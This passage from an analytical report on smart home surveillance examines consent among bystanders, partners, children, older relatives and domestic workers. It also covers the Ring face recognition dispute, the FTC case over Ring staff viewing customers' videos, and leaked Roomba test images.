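Many of those who answered "it depends" wanted to hear the reason first. One would have switched a device off over a cultural concern but not for a cousin who was afraid of government eavesdropping. Another would have to "evaluate their objections", a phrase the paper uses in its title. But a person who is free to refuse doesn't have to persuade anyone first, just as a patient can decline a blood test without convincing the doctor.

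The table also shows, more encouragingly, that about two-thirds of respondents said they would have done something for a visiting friend, though hardly anyone reported having asked. People tend to be more generous in surveys than in practice, but many objections would probably succeed if anyone made them.

### Telling people is not the same as asking them

Giving bystanders better information is the obvious remedy, so it matters whether people accept being informed instead of being asked. In a survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, respondents rated thousands of possible data flows from smart devices on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The scores below are averages for each combination of condition and recipient, and the range runs from the least to the most acceptable recipient.

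| Condition attached to the data flow | Range of average scores |
|---|---|
| The owner has given consent | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 to 0.40 |
| The company stores the data indefinitely | −1.53 to −0.87 |

Consent was the only condition under which people, on average, rated a data flow acceptable regardless of who received the data, including the police and intelligence agencies. Notification helped, but people still rated flows to some recipients clearly unacceptable. They rated flows permitted by a privacy policy slightly higher than flows with no condition attached, but still unacceptable for almost every recipient.

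The study can't show that the owner's consent is what matters because, as the first section noted, its questions covered only information about the owner. Respondents may have been approving of the owner's authority over the device, or of the principle that people should agree to the use of data about themselves. Both views call for the owner's consent when the data is about the owner, but the second calls for the visitor's consent when the data is about a visitor. The respondents were also younger and better educated than Americans in general.

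Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, gave 761 Americans short descriptions of situations in which smart home devices collected bystanders' data, and compared judgments from the owner's and the bystander's points of view. They start from the observation that bystanders' preferences vary and may differ from those of the device's main users, so an owner who guesses what her guests would accept may be wrong.

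### The argument over Ring's opt-in

Ring's face recognition feature led to a public dispute over consent. In October 2025, Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Amazon's chief executive asking how Ring would obtain informed consent from everyone it scanned, including passers-by, delivery workers and guests (Markey, 2025). He acknowledged that owners have to opt in, but argued that this safeguard "does not extend" to people who appear on camera. They receive no notice and have no chance to decline.

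EFF made a similar argument about the people the software has to scan, who include postal workers, political canvassers and children selling cookies. Ring has no relationship with most of them and no way to ask for their consent. EFF concludes that Amazon cannot get everyone's consent, and that the company may have consent obligations of its own that it can't pass to its customers.

Amazon (2025) replied to the senator three weeks later. On consent, it wrote that customers agree to follow the law and that the app reminds them they may need other people's consent. It referred him to the same answer for his question about notifying the people scanned. Ring had also pointed to the in-app reminder when EFF asked earlier whether it would try to obtain consent from anyone other than camera owners.

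Amazon's argument about practicality is reasonable. The company doesn't know who an unnamed face belongs to, and to ask for that person's consent it would have to identify them and find their contact details, which would be a greater intrusion. The owner is better placed to ask, as she at least knows whom she invited. Amazon also argued that face recognition is common in home cameras and that customers expect it, but customers' expectations have little bearing on people who aren't customers.

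The practical argument might excuse the scan itself, which recognition requires, but not Ring's choice to keep the faces of people who match nobody. If Ring can't get consent for a practice that needs it, stopping is as logical as continuing.

Asked about deletion, Amazon replied that anyone who appears in somebody else's recording should contact the device's owner. Markey (2026) pointed out that people would have to make a separate request to every home they visit. Suppose a courier delivers to 1,000 addresses, 18% of which have an AI doorbell (the share of American adults with one in the Pew survey), and that a quarter of those doorbells use face recognition, which is a guess. The courier would have to write to 45 owners without knowing which of the 1,000 they were. Even if an owner agreed to delete his profile, the doorbell would create a new one at his next delivery.

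Senator Markey also wrote that owners can keep face data indefinitely, which is still largely true. Under Ring's current rules, the company deletes the whole library only after 180 days in which no camera recognises anybody. In a house where people live, a camera recognises someone every day, so a named visitor's profile stays until the owner deletes it.

Hawkins (2026) reports in *This Popular Video Doorbell Feature Is Leading To Lawsuits* that by September 2026 people had sued over both Ring's and Google's features. The courts' decisions will not settle whether consent is the right test for a camera on somebody's front door. People who think the present system fails are divided on that question.

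### Repairing consent

Some researchers think the system would work if owners and manufacturers took asking for consent more seriously. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* recommends that companies supply stickers, consent form templates, and concrete advice, such as putting up a notice and turning off sound if a camera faces a public path. He and colleagues propose a guest mode with an explicit opt-in, and a way for bystanders to request deletion themselves. *How to Respect Bystanders' Privacy in Smart Homes* (2024) describes three workshops in which ten participants designed ways to inform guests while also respecting the owner's preferences.

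This approach fits the survey evidence fairly well. Bystanders mostly want to know what is going on, many owners would oblige a friend who asked, and neither side needs a new law for this. It also leaves people free to agree, as most probably would.

Asking for consent works best between people who know each other and have time to talk. A neighbour would depend on the owner's goodwill, and barely a third of owners in the survey would switch a device off for a neighbour without conditions. A courier with a hundred stops would find even a perfect consent process at each door a nuisance, and would soon agree to everything, as the owner does with a privacy policy that takes an hour to read.

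### Limiting collection instead

The legal scholar Daniel Solove has long argued that people can't protect their privacy by making one consent decision after another, because there are too many companies, the terms are too hard to assess, and the harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless on their own. The courier is an extreme case of the first problem, and the week of sensor readings in the last section illustrates the last.

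Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, who study the ethics and law of data, describe a problem that would remain even if everyone read every word of the terms. They call it privacy dependency, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what other people do and disclose. They identify three sources of it, all of which occur at home. A person can be exposed by her ties to others, as when a friend's speaker records her news, or by her similarity to others, as when software guesses her habits from those of comparable households. She can also be exposed by her difference from others. If three of four housemates have set up voice profiles, the fourth is easy to identify as the resident whose voice never matches.

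*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* describes the effect of home surveillance on bystanders as a negative externality. The owner gains security while bystanders lose some privacy, much as a factory's neighbours breathe its smoke. Societies usually deal with smoke by restricting what factories may emit, rather than by asking each neighbour for consent.

Home devices could be subject to rules or defaults that apply whether or not anyone agrees. A manufacturer might have to discard unmatched faces immediately, or ship doorbells that don't record sound from the pavement. Based on their survey, Apthorpe and colleagues similarly suggested default limits on what devices collect and where they send it. Some American law already takes this approach, and EFF reads Maryland's privacy statute as essentially barring companies from collecting bystanders' biometric data.

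The main objection to limits is that they also bind people who would happily agree to be recognized. A blind owner might want her doorbell to tell her which friend is outside, and all her friends might be glad to help. A rule could allow this if the system stored only people who had enrolled themselves, but the software would still have to scan strangers to tell them apart from her friends. Supporters of limits therefore have to decide whether a scan that leaves no record is acceptable without consent. Those who think it is can accept face recognition at the door under a strict rule like this one, while the rest have to oppose the feature even for the blind owner. Markey's call for Amazon to abandon the feature suggests the second position.

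### Letting hosts decide

A third view is that the owner's agreement is enough because it is her house. Hosts decide whether guests take off their shoes, whether the dog stays in the room and whether anyone may smoke. Guests who dislike the rules can decline the invitation, and most would think it rude to demand changes. On this view the host also decides whether to have a camera, and the respondent who felt that friends' devices weren't his to decide about was right.

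Cobb and colleagues found participants who felt strongly that nobody should record them without their consent, and just as strongly that people may install whatever devices they like in their own homes. Some admitted that the two beliefs conflicted.

The comparison with shoes is fair up to a point. A guest can see a shoe rack, understands the rule, and stops following it when he goes home. He can't see that the doorbell has made a template of his face, which may stay on a company's servers long after he has left. A host who relies on her authority over the house should therefore at least tell people the rules, which is much of what advocates of better notices want. Her authority is stronger over a recording that stays in the house than over one she lets a company store, and weakest over the neighbour, who never came in.

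A home can also have more than one host. Of the 35 people in Cobb and colleagues' survey who lived with housemates, 23% had seen devices at home that they didn't own, compared with 12% of all respondents. One focus group member had written into the lease that new housemates could not bring in anything voice-activated.

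## How residents watch one another: partners, children, older relatives and domestic workers

A housemate who can write a ban on voice assistants into the lease is in a strong position. Many people who live with a device's owner have no such agreement and rely on the owner for money, care, wages or a place to live.

*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) uses the term "intimate threats" for privacy violations among partners, relatives, friends and carers. Security specialists mostly plan for hackers, companies and governments. The paper cites a review of 40 academic analyses of smart home security, which together considered 29 kinds of attacker but almost never an abusive partner. According to *Still unsafe*, a paper on women's online safety, developers designed early smart home systems for a "harmonious household" and so did not account for an owner who wants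 to harm the people he lives with.

Intimate threats are also harder to judge than a hacker's attack, because a father, unlike a stranger, has good reason to watch the baby monitor. Levy and Schneier point out that relatives have moral and often legal duties to look after each other, and need information to do it. Motives can also be mixed. In one of their examples, a husband checks when his wife is on her way home both to start dinner and to know that she isn't visiting a certain person.

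### How an account becomes power over people

Before home cameras, someone who wanted to watch a partner or a nanny generally had to be in the house, where the other person could see them too. The owner of a camera account can watch from elsewhere without being seen. The account's features all have sensible purposes, but they also give the owner power over everyone else who lives or works in the house.

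| Feature | Ordinary purpose | Power over other people in the home |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | Somebody has to manage the settings | Decides who else gets access, and can usually withdraw it |
| Remote viewing | Checking the house from work | Can watch at any moment, while the person on camera can't tell whether anyone is looking |
| Alerts | Learning that a parcel has arrived | Hears of every arrival and departure without making any effort |
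| Searchable history | Finding out when something happened | Can check what someone said about her day against a record of it |

Stored video probably adds the most to what a partner can learn from a doorbell camera. A woman who goes out twice a day passes the doorbell four times, so 180 days of video, the longest period Ring offers, would contain about 720 of her departures and returns. If the software recognises her face, her partner needs only a few seconds to find every Thursday she came home late.

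A resident who doesn't own the account can't check on the owner in the same way unless the owner allows it. Giving everyone in the house a login helps, but the owner can usually cancel those logins, and some controls, such as managing Ring's face library, remain available only to the owner.

He and colleagues also asked the domestic workers they interviewed in the UK about the workers' own homes, and found that men often ran the devices while women were "passenger" users. One participant's father had bought the cameras, and only he could manage, delete or share the recordings, because he saw himself as the head of the family. Another participant's family seems to have relied on everyone's agreement. Relatives sometimes glanced at each other through the camera but thought that secret monitoring would go against their values.

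### Partners

Many couples willingly share information about their movements. Levy and Schneier mention people who want a partner to know when they are coming home, or to follow their location while they walk alone at night. Parents who travel for work use the baby monitor to check whether their partner has put the baby to bed.

The case for monitoring is strongest when both partners want it, both have the same access, and either can stop it without an argument. It can also be strong when someone is in real danger and an outsider sets the limits. American courts sometimes require a parent with a history of alcoholism to use a breathalyser with face recognition as a condition of seeing the children. If the parent fails the test, the other parent gets a text message saying that a visit isn't safe that day. A judge has decided that the risk justifies the monitoring and what it should cover,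 whereas no outsider reviews one partner's decision to put a camera in the kitchen.

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which one person takes over another's daily life, for example by monitoring them, cutting them off from friends or controlling their money. *From housing to home and belonging*, a review of women's housing and mental health, describes it as a type of domestic abuse that is now a separate crime in the UK. Men experience it too. In *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland*, participants described being monitored and controlled, including through smart devices.

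*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of home devices in abusive relationships. Between June 2022 and April 2023, the researchers interviewed 17 advocates who help survivors and three survivors in the United States. The participants described 39 cases, some involving trackers outside the home. The table covers what they reported about devices inside the home.

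| What the abuser did | Participants who mentioned it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Watched or listened through a hidden device | 13 |
| Watched or listened through a device the partner knew about | 11 |
| Disturbed the home remotely, for instance with lights or heating | 7 |
| Followed comings and goings through activity records | 5 |
| Kept watching through known devices after moving out | 4 |
| Followed what the partner watched, searched for or planned | 3 |
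| Cut off the partner's access to the internet or the house | 2 |

The counts can't show how common each kind of abuse is. Most participants were describing clients' experiences, nearly all were women, and most were white. The researchers caution against reading much into the frequencies. But the second row is striking because it covers devices that couples had often bought for a good reason, such as watching a child or a pet. Several advocates said clients overlooked these devices because they had always been there.

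One survivor had cameras, a connected garage door and an alarm system at home, all of which could reveal when she came and went. She described it as "the equivalent of feeling like you're in jail", which gave the study its title. Another survivor's partner said he couldn't see the doorbell's video on his phone. The survivor checked the settings and found his phone on the list of authorised devices. The doorbell kept a log of live viewing, but he could have deleted the entries.

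Survivors often can't prove what is happening. An advocate described a client whose partner was harassing her through the thermostat. Nobody else could have changed it, but she had no evidence against him because these devices typically don't record who changes a setting. An abuser can exploit that doubt to make a partner distrust her own memory and senses, which is known as gaslighting. A review of earlier findings, *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri and Ben Salem, 2020), concluded that smart homes make domestic abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser. The thermostat case suggests why, since the partner could act from a distance and left almost no evidence.

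Disabled people may have more of these devices and find it harder to do without them. Pickering, in *When technology hurts*, reports on interviews with 15 disabled women who had sought help with abuse carried out through technology. One had lived with cameras in every room and smart devices throughout the house.

Nobody has good figures for how many people experience abuse of this kind. The British charity Refuge (2025) said its specialist team for technology-related and economic abuse received 62% more referrals between January and September 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Most cases included concerns about hidden microphones or cameras at home. *Lessons from the Frontline*, published by NO MORE, a campaign against domestic violence, gives a rise of 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. Referrals also rise when more people know that help exists, and the team deals with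 phones and bank accounts as well as home devices, so these figures measure demand for the service better than they measure abuse. In a YouGov poll for Refuge, 42% of UK adults had heard nothing about abusers using technology such as smart devices to monitor or control someone.

### Why a survivor may leave the camera where it is

About half of the participants in the study by Stephenson and colleagues said that an abuser may notice if the survivor unplugs the device. He may get a notification, lose the video feed, or come home and find the device gone. He may then replace it, demand an explanation or become more violent. Jennifer Becker, a lawyer at the American women's rights group Legal Momentum, has given the same warning. An advocate in the study said that for some clients, being careful what they say and living with the surveillance is a matter of life and death.

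Survivors of abuse also face practical obstacles to removing or changing a device. One client couldn't easily give up the smart lights that her abuser was misusing, because she needed some light to feel comfortable and sleep. Removing a device can also destroy evidence. Sometimes the survivor has no right to change it. One survivor's partner had moved out, but his Ring account still controlled the doorbell, and Amazon said it couldn't separate the two without his password. The survivor was also told that control of the smart light bulbs would have to be settled in divorce court.

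Ordinary security advice can put a survivor of domestic abuse in danger. Refuge warns in its guide to securing home devices that the person monitoring the reader may notice any changes, and it directs anyone who may be at risk to its specialists first. A survivor may therefore have decided carefully to leave a camera in place, and nobody should take that for consent.

Levy and Schneier argue that privacy protection should not depend on what a device reveals, even when it exposes someone who has behaved badly. They mention a man whose affair came to light when an internet-connected scale sent his lover's weight to his partner's phone. Their argument seems right even if many people would feel that he deserved it, since a designer can't build a scale that exposes only people who have behaved badly.

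### Children and teenagers

Monitoring babies and toddlers is part of looking after them, because a baby can't call for help in words and a toddler can't judge the danger of a staircase. A camera over the cot lets a parent sleep in another room. Few people object to this. The case for monitoring weakens as children get older but doesn't disappear, because teenagers can face serious dangers that they hide from their parents.

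Parents also face pressure to monitor their children. Levy and Schneier note that American mothers have faced charges of child abuse or endangerment for letting children wait in a car or play in a park while they ran errands or went to a job interview, a risk that falls hardest on poorer women and women of colour. Companies that sell tracking products appeal to parents' fears in their advertising. A parent who buys a camera may be worried less about her son than about what other people would say if something happened to him.

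In a Pew survey that Levy and Schneier cite, 48% of American parents had looked through their teenager's phone records or messages, 16% had tracked their teenager's location by phone, and half knew the password to their teenager's email. The figures are several years old and concern phones. Another study they cite found that parents with cameras or sensors at the entrance routinely tracked when their teenagers came and went. Surveys of this kind don't show whether monitoring makes anyone safer.

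A parent's permission is different from a child's consent. A parent may decide for a young child because the child can't, and only so far as the decision serves the child's interests. Medical researchers therefore commonly ask a parent for permission and also ask children who are old enough to understand whether they are willing to take part.

The parent who wants a camera at home is also the person who consents to it on the child's behalf. In a hospital, by contrast, the doctor proposes something and the parent judges whether it is good for the child, so each is a check on the other. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* describes parental consent at home as circular, because the parent giving it is also the threat to the child's privacy. Most parents use this authority well, but asking for parental consent does not protect a child from a parent who misuses it.

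Children's competence to consent also develops gradually. A four-year-old can understand that "Mummy can see you on her phone", and a nine-year-old can say whether she minds a camera in the playroom. A fifteen-year-old can understand most of what an adult can about the front door camera, including that it shows who walked her home. If nobody reconsiders a camera after the nursery years, it can easily still be running when the child is fifteen. Parents could treat permission as expiring and ask again every year or so, giving the child's answer a little more weight each time.

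The usual argument for leaving teenagers unwatched is that they need practice at being trusted. A boy who promises to be in by ten and keeps his word gives his mother some reason to trust him, but if an alert would have told her he was late, she learns only that he comes home on time when he is monitored. Monitoring can also reduce conflict, since she doesn't have to wait up or question him over breakfast. Some teenagers may well prefer a camera by the door to a parent in the hall. The boy's view matters, and so does whether he knows about the camera, because secret monitoring of a competent teenager will look like spying if he finds out.

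Parents may be right to watch a girl more closely than she would like if she faces a specific danger, such as self-harm or an adult who has been pursuing her. A general worry about teenagers is a much weaker reason, because it would justify watching every teenager all the time. Levy and Schneier suggest that even well-meant monitoring has another cost, which is that it can get people used to surveillance as a way of controlling others. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk rather than a measured effect.

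Parents' authority also stops with their own children. A nine-year-old who comes to play is on camera too, and only her own parents can give permission for her. Some parents pass the watching on to others. A few of the workers He and colleagues interviewed said that employers had asked them to monitor what children, mostly aged 6 to 12, said to smart speakers. One who had read a child's questions said it "felt like a privacy intrusion for both me and the child". (Companies' storage of children's voice recordings is a separate problem, covered in the section on microphones.)

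### Older relatives

An older woman who falls in her bathroom on Friday evening may lie there until somebody visits on Sunday. That risk is the best argument for monitoring anyone at home, and many older people agree with it.

*User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance* (Percy Campbell, Buchan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies of people aged 50 and over living in the community. Nine reported enthusiasm about safety. Some participants preferred sensors to moving into an institution, where they expected less privacy and limits on visitors.

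The medical evidence for monitoring older people at home is uneven. Chan, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence and User Considerations of Home Health Monitoring for Older Adults*, collected 94 systematic reviews and rated only 23 of them as medium or high quality. Among those, five of six reviews found that monitoring people with heart failure or chronic lung disease reduced hospital admissions. Long-term general monitoring, which is closer to what families do when they put a camera in a parent's hall, had the least evidence. One review of technology for people with degenerative conditions found that it improved safety but didn't reduce admissions to care homes. Cameras may help a particular parent stay at home, but research hasn't shown that they generally do.

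Research on these systems often omits ethics. Felber, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, analysed 156 articles published between 2000 and 2020 and sorted the concerns they found into seven categories.

| Category | Typical concern | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Cameras, and who gets the data | 58 |
| Human and artificial relationships | Machines replacing visits and human touch | 54 |
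| Autonomy | Losing control or becoming more dependent | 40 |
| Responsibility | Carers who relax too much, or face more alerts and more work | 25 |
| Ageism and stigma | Looking frail, old or forgetful to others | 24 |
| Trust | Mistrust of the technology | 19 |
| Other | Raised only in theoretical papers | 4 |
| None mentioned | | 55 |

Of the 144 empirical articles, 55 (more than a third) mentioned no ethical issue, while every non-empirical article mentioned at least one. The counts also cover topics other than surveillance. About a third of the empirical articles concerned assistive robots, which probably explains why so many articles discuss machines replacing people.

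Felber and colleagues found that caregivers and researchers often worried about privacy more than older people did. Older people tended to care more about cost and ease of use, and would trade privacy for safety and for staying at home. According to several papers, preferences differ too much to generalise. Some older people felt that "eyes" were watching them even when the system had no camera.

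Percy Campbell and colleagues report that 13 of their 15 studies discussed users' privacy concerns. This sounds close to unanimous, but four of the 13 found that people had few or limited concerns. Three others appear to be based on the same survey of 239 people in India, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. The more useful result concerns the type of device. Participants generally disliked cameras most and accepted motion and environmental sensors most readily. (The earlier section on such sensors explains how much they can still reveal.)

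Older people don't always want their relatives to be the ones monitoring them. A mother may not mind a nurse knowing how often she gets up at night but strongly object to her son knowing. In one small British focus group, participants preferred to share their data with health professionals rather than with family and friends, though people in other studies were happy for relatives to have it.

### Capacity, refusal and dignity

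For *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues interviewed 20 relatives of people with mild cognitive impairment in Guiyang, China, in the first half of 2024. Mild cognitive impairment is a stage between normal ageing and dementia in which people have memory trouble but can often manage daily life. The relatives were worn out. One relative bought a monitoring device because their father had begun to wander at night and might fall.

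Several carers were also uneasy about what they had installed. A man with a camera in his mother's room felt uncomfortable watching her change her clothes or rest. Another carer said that surveillance the community had put in to stop a father getting lost also covered the living room, so it recorded the rest of the family. None of the carers quoted on cameras mentions asking the parent about them, and the researchers didn't interview the parents.

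Many of those parents could probably have answered. Capacity, the ability to make a decision for oneself, depends on the decision and can also vary with the time of day. A man who can no longer manage his bank account may still understand that his son wants to film his bedroom, and may know that he doesn't want it. A diagnosis alone therefore doesn't establish whether someone can refuse a camera.

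Wang, Tannou and colleagues (2023), in *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns*, distinguish autonomy from independence. An autonomous person acts on her own will and may choose to accept help, while an independent person needs none. A woman who relies on a carer to dress her can still decide who watches. They also recommend attention to supported decision-making, in which other people help someone understand the options and express a choice instead of choosing for her. For a camera, this could mean showing the woman its picture on her daughter's phone, trying the camera for a week, and asking her again.

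If an older relative can decide for herself and refuses monitoring, her family should accept her decision, even if she is taking a risk. People of 40 take risks in their own homes without having to justify them. If she can't decide, the family has to work out what she would have wanted and what is good for her now, and look for the least intrusive way to provide it. The articles Felber and colleagues reviewed differ on whether cognitive impairment justifies more intrusive monitoring or whether everybody deserves the same privacy. Wang and colleagues point out that people with cognitive impairment may be at greater risk and need more monitoring, but are also less able to say what they want or to know who has access to the information.

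An older relative's dignity matters even if she never knows she is being watched. The son in Guiyang was uneasy although his mother may not have known that he could see her. A fall sensor without a camera, or a camera that he opened only after an alert, would have prevented much of his unease and her exposure.

Families often present monitoring as a condition of staying at home. A hard choice can still be a free one, as when a patient agrees to surgery because the alternative is worse, but it matters who limited the options. If a woman can't safely live alone without some kind of alarm, her frailty limits her choice and nobody is pressuring her. If her children tell her to choose between a camera and a care home when a fall sensor or a daily visit would be enough, they are limiting her choice themselves. Felber and colleagues also found that some older people accept technology to avoid burdening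 others. If a woman agrees mainly for her daughter's sake, her agreement still counts, but her daughter should know the reason.

One participant in a study that Percy Campbell and colleagues reviewed had the monitoring system taken out of her home. She liked standing in her hallway, and each time she did, the system raised an alarm and alerted staff.

### Domestic workers

Parents who leave a baby with someone they met two weeks ago have a serious reason to want a camera. The baby can't tell them how the day went, and a carer who mistreats a child or a confused older person is unlikely to report it. Footage can also protect the worker. Some of the 18 domestic workers whom He and colleagues interviewed said that recordings could show that they had done good work or settle a dispute. One said that she and a child might remember an event differently. Another, who worked for a government official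 with bodyguards and more than 20 cameras, felt "100% secure".

Most people accept some cameras at work, and employers can fairly argue that their home is a workplace too. But a live-in worker also sleeps there, her employer may be her landlord, and she usually has no colleagues or personnel department to turn to. One nanny told He and colleagues that a previous employer had put cameras in her bedroom.

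He and colleagues also summarise earlier work. Two studies by Bernd and colleagues found that nannies often had little control over the cameras and that open communication and informed consent would help to build trust. Abu-Salma and colleagues found that domestic workers were generally comfortable with smart speakers and televisions but uneasy about indoor cameras, while employers put household safety first. Choe and colleagues found that owners were more reluctant to tell domestic workers about their devices than to tell relatives or friends, although domestic workers may spend eight hours a day in front of the camera.

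Newer cameras give employers more information for judging domestic workers. Some live-in workers found cameras with crying detection worse than ordinary ones, because an employer could compare the time of the alert with the time the nanny picked up the baby. The log wouldn't show if she had been changing another child. One worker remembered a camera turning to face her while she was holding a crying baby. She also found a previous domestic worker's name in the data on an employer's smart speaker, and wondered what the speaker would keep about her.

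### Why a worker's agreement may not be free

The simplest way to test whether consent is free is to ask what happens if the person refuses. A nanny who refuses a camera may lose her job, her reference and perhaps her lodging, and if her visa depends on the job, she may have to leave the country. Several of the workers He and colleagues interviewed felt unable to refuse homes with intrusive surveillance because they feared losing the job, endangering a visa or being blacklisted by an agency. The researchers call the workers' consent "largely nominal".

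The workers said that employment agencies sided with the employers, who pay the agencies. One said that agencies also charged workers 20% to 30% of their first month's salary. Another asked for guidance on privacy and was told that it wasn't part of the service. Contracts often didn't mention cameras, or used a vague term such as "CCTV" that could cover a camera with sound detection and stored behaviour logs. He and colleagues interviewed only workers, not agencies or employers, and didn't inspect any devices.

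A domestic worker's consent to cameras is freer if she hears about them before she accepts the job and the contract lists where they are, who can watch, and when the employer will delete the recordings. It also helps if she has somewhere private to sleep and take breaks. Workers proposed several of these terms themselves. Even with these terms, she still depends on the job, which is a good reason to treat some places, such as her bedroom and bathroom, as off limits even if she agrees to cameras there.

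*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, a study of smart homes in Jordan, shows how much domestic workers' dependence on their employers matters, and how a privacy law can fail to help. Many domestic workers there are migrants under a sponsorship system called *kafala*, and can't resign, change employers or leave the country without the employer's written approval. The researchers reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022, before Jordan passed a data protection law in 2023, and carried out 28 new ones in 2025, 16 of them with people interviewed in 2022. They spoke to domestic workers, householders, regulators, labour law experts and activists.

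In 2022, householders mostly cited safety to justify their cameras. One said the family needed to know that everything was all right when they were out. By 2025, householders were also citing the law. "The law does not say we cannot use cameras," one said. The law recognises privacy rights but doesn't clearly set out how they apply inside a private home, and householders took this as permission. A labour law expert said that there is a law but no one checks whether it is followed.

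The researchers call this a "compliance paradox", in which a law meant to protect privacy gives people new reasons to monitor. No law prohibited home cameras in 2022 either, but an employer could then say only that nobody had thought about them. Once a country has written privacy rules without making clear how they apply to homes, he can say that lawmakers considered home cameras and didn't object.

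In 2022 some of the workers had questioned the cameras or tried to negotiate, but three years later they mostly described adapting. "Nobody asked me... the camera was just there," said one, and another said, "I cannot say anything." An activist told the researchers that apparent acceptance is often a way to survive.

The law may not have caused this change. Homes also acquired many more connected devices between 2022 and 2025, and the second round included only seven workers and seven householders. The evidence that householders now use the law as a justification is more direct because they said so themselves, but it comes from only a few people. Although *kafala* is not typical of other countries, a nanny in Britain whose visa depends on her employer faces a milder version of the same problem.

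### How being watched changes behaviour

One worker in the UK said of the cameras, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself." A worker in Jordan said almost the same: "You start acting for the camera, not just doing your job." Others in Jordan avoided certain parts of the house and actions that someone could misinterpret. Some workers there spoke of stress and anxiety, and one said she couldn't relax. Workers in the UK worried that an employer would see a break, or a moment off camera, as laziness.

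People often install cameras to change behaviour, which is good if it stops a carer from hitting a child. But the fear cameras create can also make workers give in to unfair demands. One worker told He and colleagues that her employer had slapped a co-worker seen on camera using a phone. When the employer later demanded the interviewee's phone, she handed it over at once.

A Hong Kong study by Johnson and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that surveillance meant to ensure safety can erode workers' trust and affect the quality of their care. A nanny who thinks mainly about how she looks on camera may avoid playing a noisy game or sitting down with a tired child. Parents who check the footage would then learn little about what she is like.

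Survivors of abuse change what they say and do in their own homes to avoid danger. The evidence for older people is more mixed. Percy Campbell and colleagues cite warnings that flagging unusual behaviour could discourage people from departing from their routines. This might have happened to the woman who liked her hallway if she had kept the alarm. But participants in two of the studies they reviewed forgot that the sensors were there.

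All this evidence comes from what people told researchers, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to volunteer. None of these studies compared the same household with and without a camera. Still, the people who describe changing their behaviour most are, fairly consistently, those with something to lose if the watcher disapproves. Someone monitored through motion sensors by a relative she trusts may not change her behaviour at all.

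Residents who forget about a sensor are spared the strain of feeling watched, but their consent also becomes weaker. In one study, researchers explained what the sensors were for, but participants later forgot the purpose and, in many cases, the sensors themselves. People who no longer know that a device is there can't decide to have it removed. A yearly reminder would give them that choice again, though it might also bring back the feeling of being watched.

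## Who outside the home gets the recordings: companies, intruders and police

When an indoor camera films a nanny at work, it usually sends the clip to the manufacturer's servers. Her employer may watch it, but the company's staff may also be able to open it, an intruder who gets into the employer's account can download it, and police can ask for it. The nanny has no account, so she will probably never find out if any of these other people see the clip.

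### What Ring's staff could watch

In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Ring over its handling of customers' videos between 2016 and early 2020. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), until September 2017 Ring let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, open every customer's videos whether or not their work required it. For example, an engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could open videos of customers in their bedrooms. Until July 2017 no technical control stopped employees and contractors from downloading the videos and passing them on.

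Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from cameras belonging to at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom", often for an hour or more a day. Ring's systems didn't flag this, but a female colleague noticed and reported him. Her supervisor at first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts, and didn't pass the report on until seeing that the man watched only "pretty girls".

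Ring tightened access in stages, but the misuse continued. In January 2018 an employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. That May another employee told a customer's ex-husband about the customer's recordings. Information like that could help an abusive partner who has lost his own login. Until February 2019, most staff did not need a customer's consent to open private videos. Ring learned of the known cases only because somebody reported them. The FTC pointed out that the company had hardly monitored access before February 2019, so Ring can't know how many other people its staff spied on.

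Some staff had a proper reason to watch, such as labelling people and objects in clips to train the detection software. Companies also had people check voice recordings for similar reasons. But before December 2017, Ring said in its terms only that it could use recordings to improve its products, and an owner could hardly guess from this that strangers might watch her children's bedroom.

According to the FTC's announcement, Ring agreed in a settlement to pay $5.8 million for refunds, tighten controls on staff access, and delete the videos and face templates it had collected before 2018. It also had to delete any algorithms it had derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully. This matters because a company that deletes its training videos normally still benefits from them through the software it trained. In 2024 the FTC sent out 117,044 refunds totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48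 each. The money went to customers, so a nanny or visitor who appeared in the videos got nothing.

Because the case was settled, no court tested the allegations. Ring told The Hill that it disagreed with them, denied breaking the law and had fixed the problems "years ago". The FTC's chronology partly supports the claim about the fixes, since it says most of the unrestricted access ended four years before the lawsuit.

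### Pictures from test robot vacuums

Recordings can also leak from a company's suppliers. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported on pictures that development versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had taken in 2020. iRobot, the manufacturer, had sent them to Scale AI, a company that hires freelancers to label images used to train software. Freelancers in Venezuela posted some of the pictures in closed social media groups, including one of a woman sitting on the toilet.

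iRobot replied that the robots were special test models and that everyone who had one at home had agreed in writing to send in data. It also said it would stop working with the supplier responsible. Some participants later told the magazine that they felt misled, because they hadn't realised that people would look at the pictures. They had signed up to help train a machine, and an agreement of that kind is a poor guide to whether someone would accept a freelancer on another continent seeing her bathroom.

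### What companies can see now

Ring currently encrypts stored video by default, but its cloud services can still open it. In August 2026 the company announced a replacement called Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE). According to Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), the camera encrypts its video with keys that change every five minutes. Ring receives a copy of the keys, uses it in an isolated part of its servers to run features the customer has switched on, such as written descriptions, and deletes it after 24 hours. After that, only the customer has lasting copies of the keys. When she plays an old clip, her app can give Ring the key for as long as Ring needs to prepare the video.

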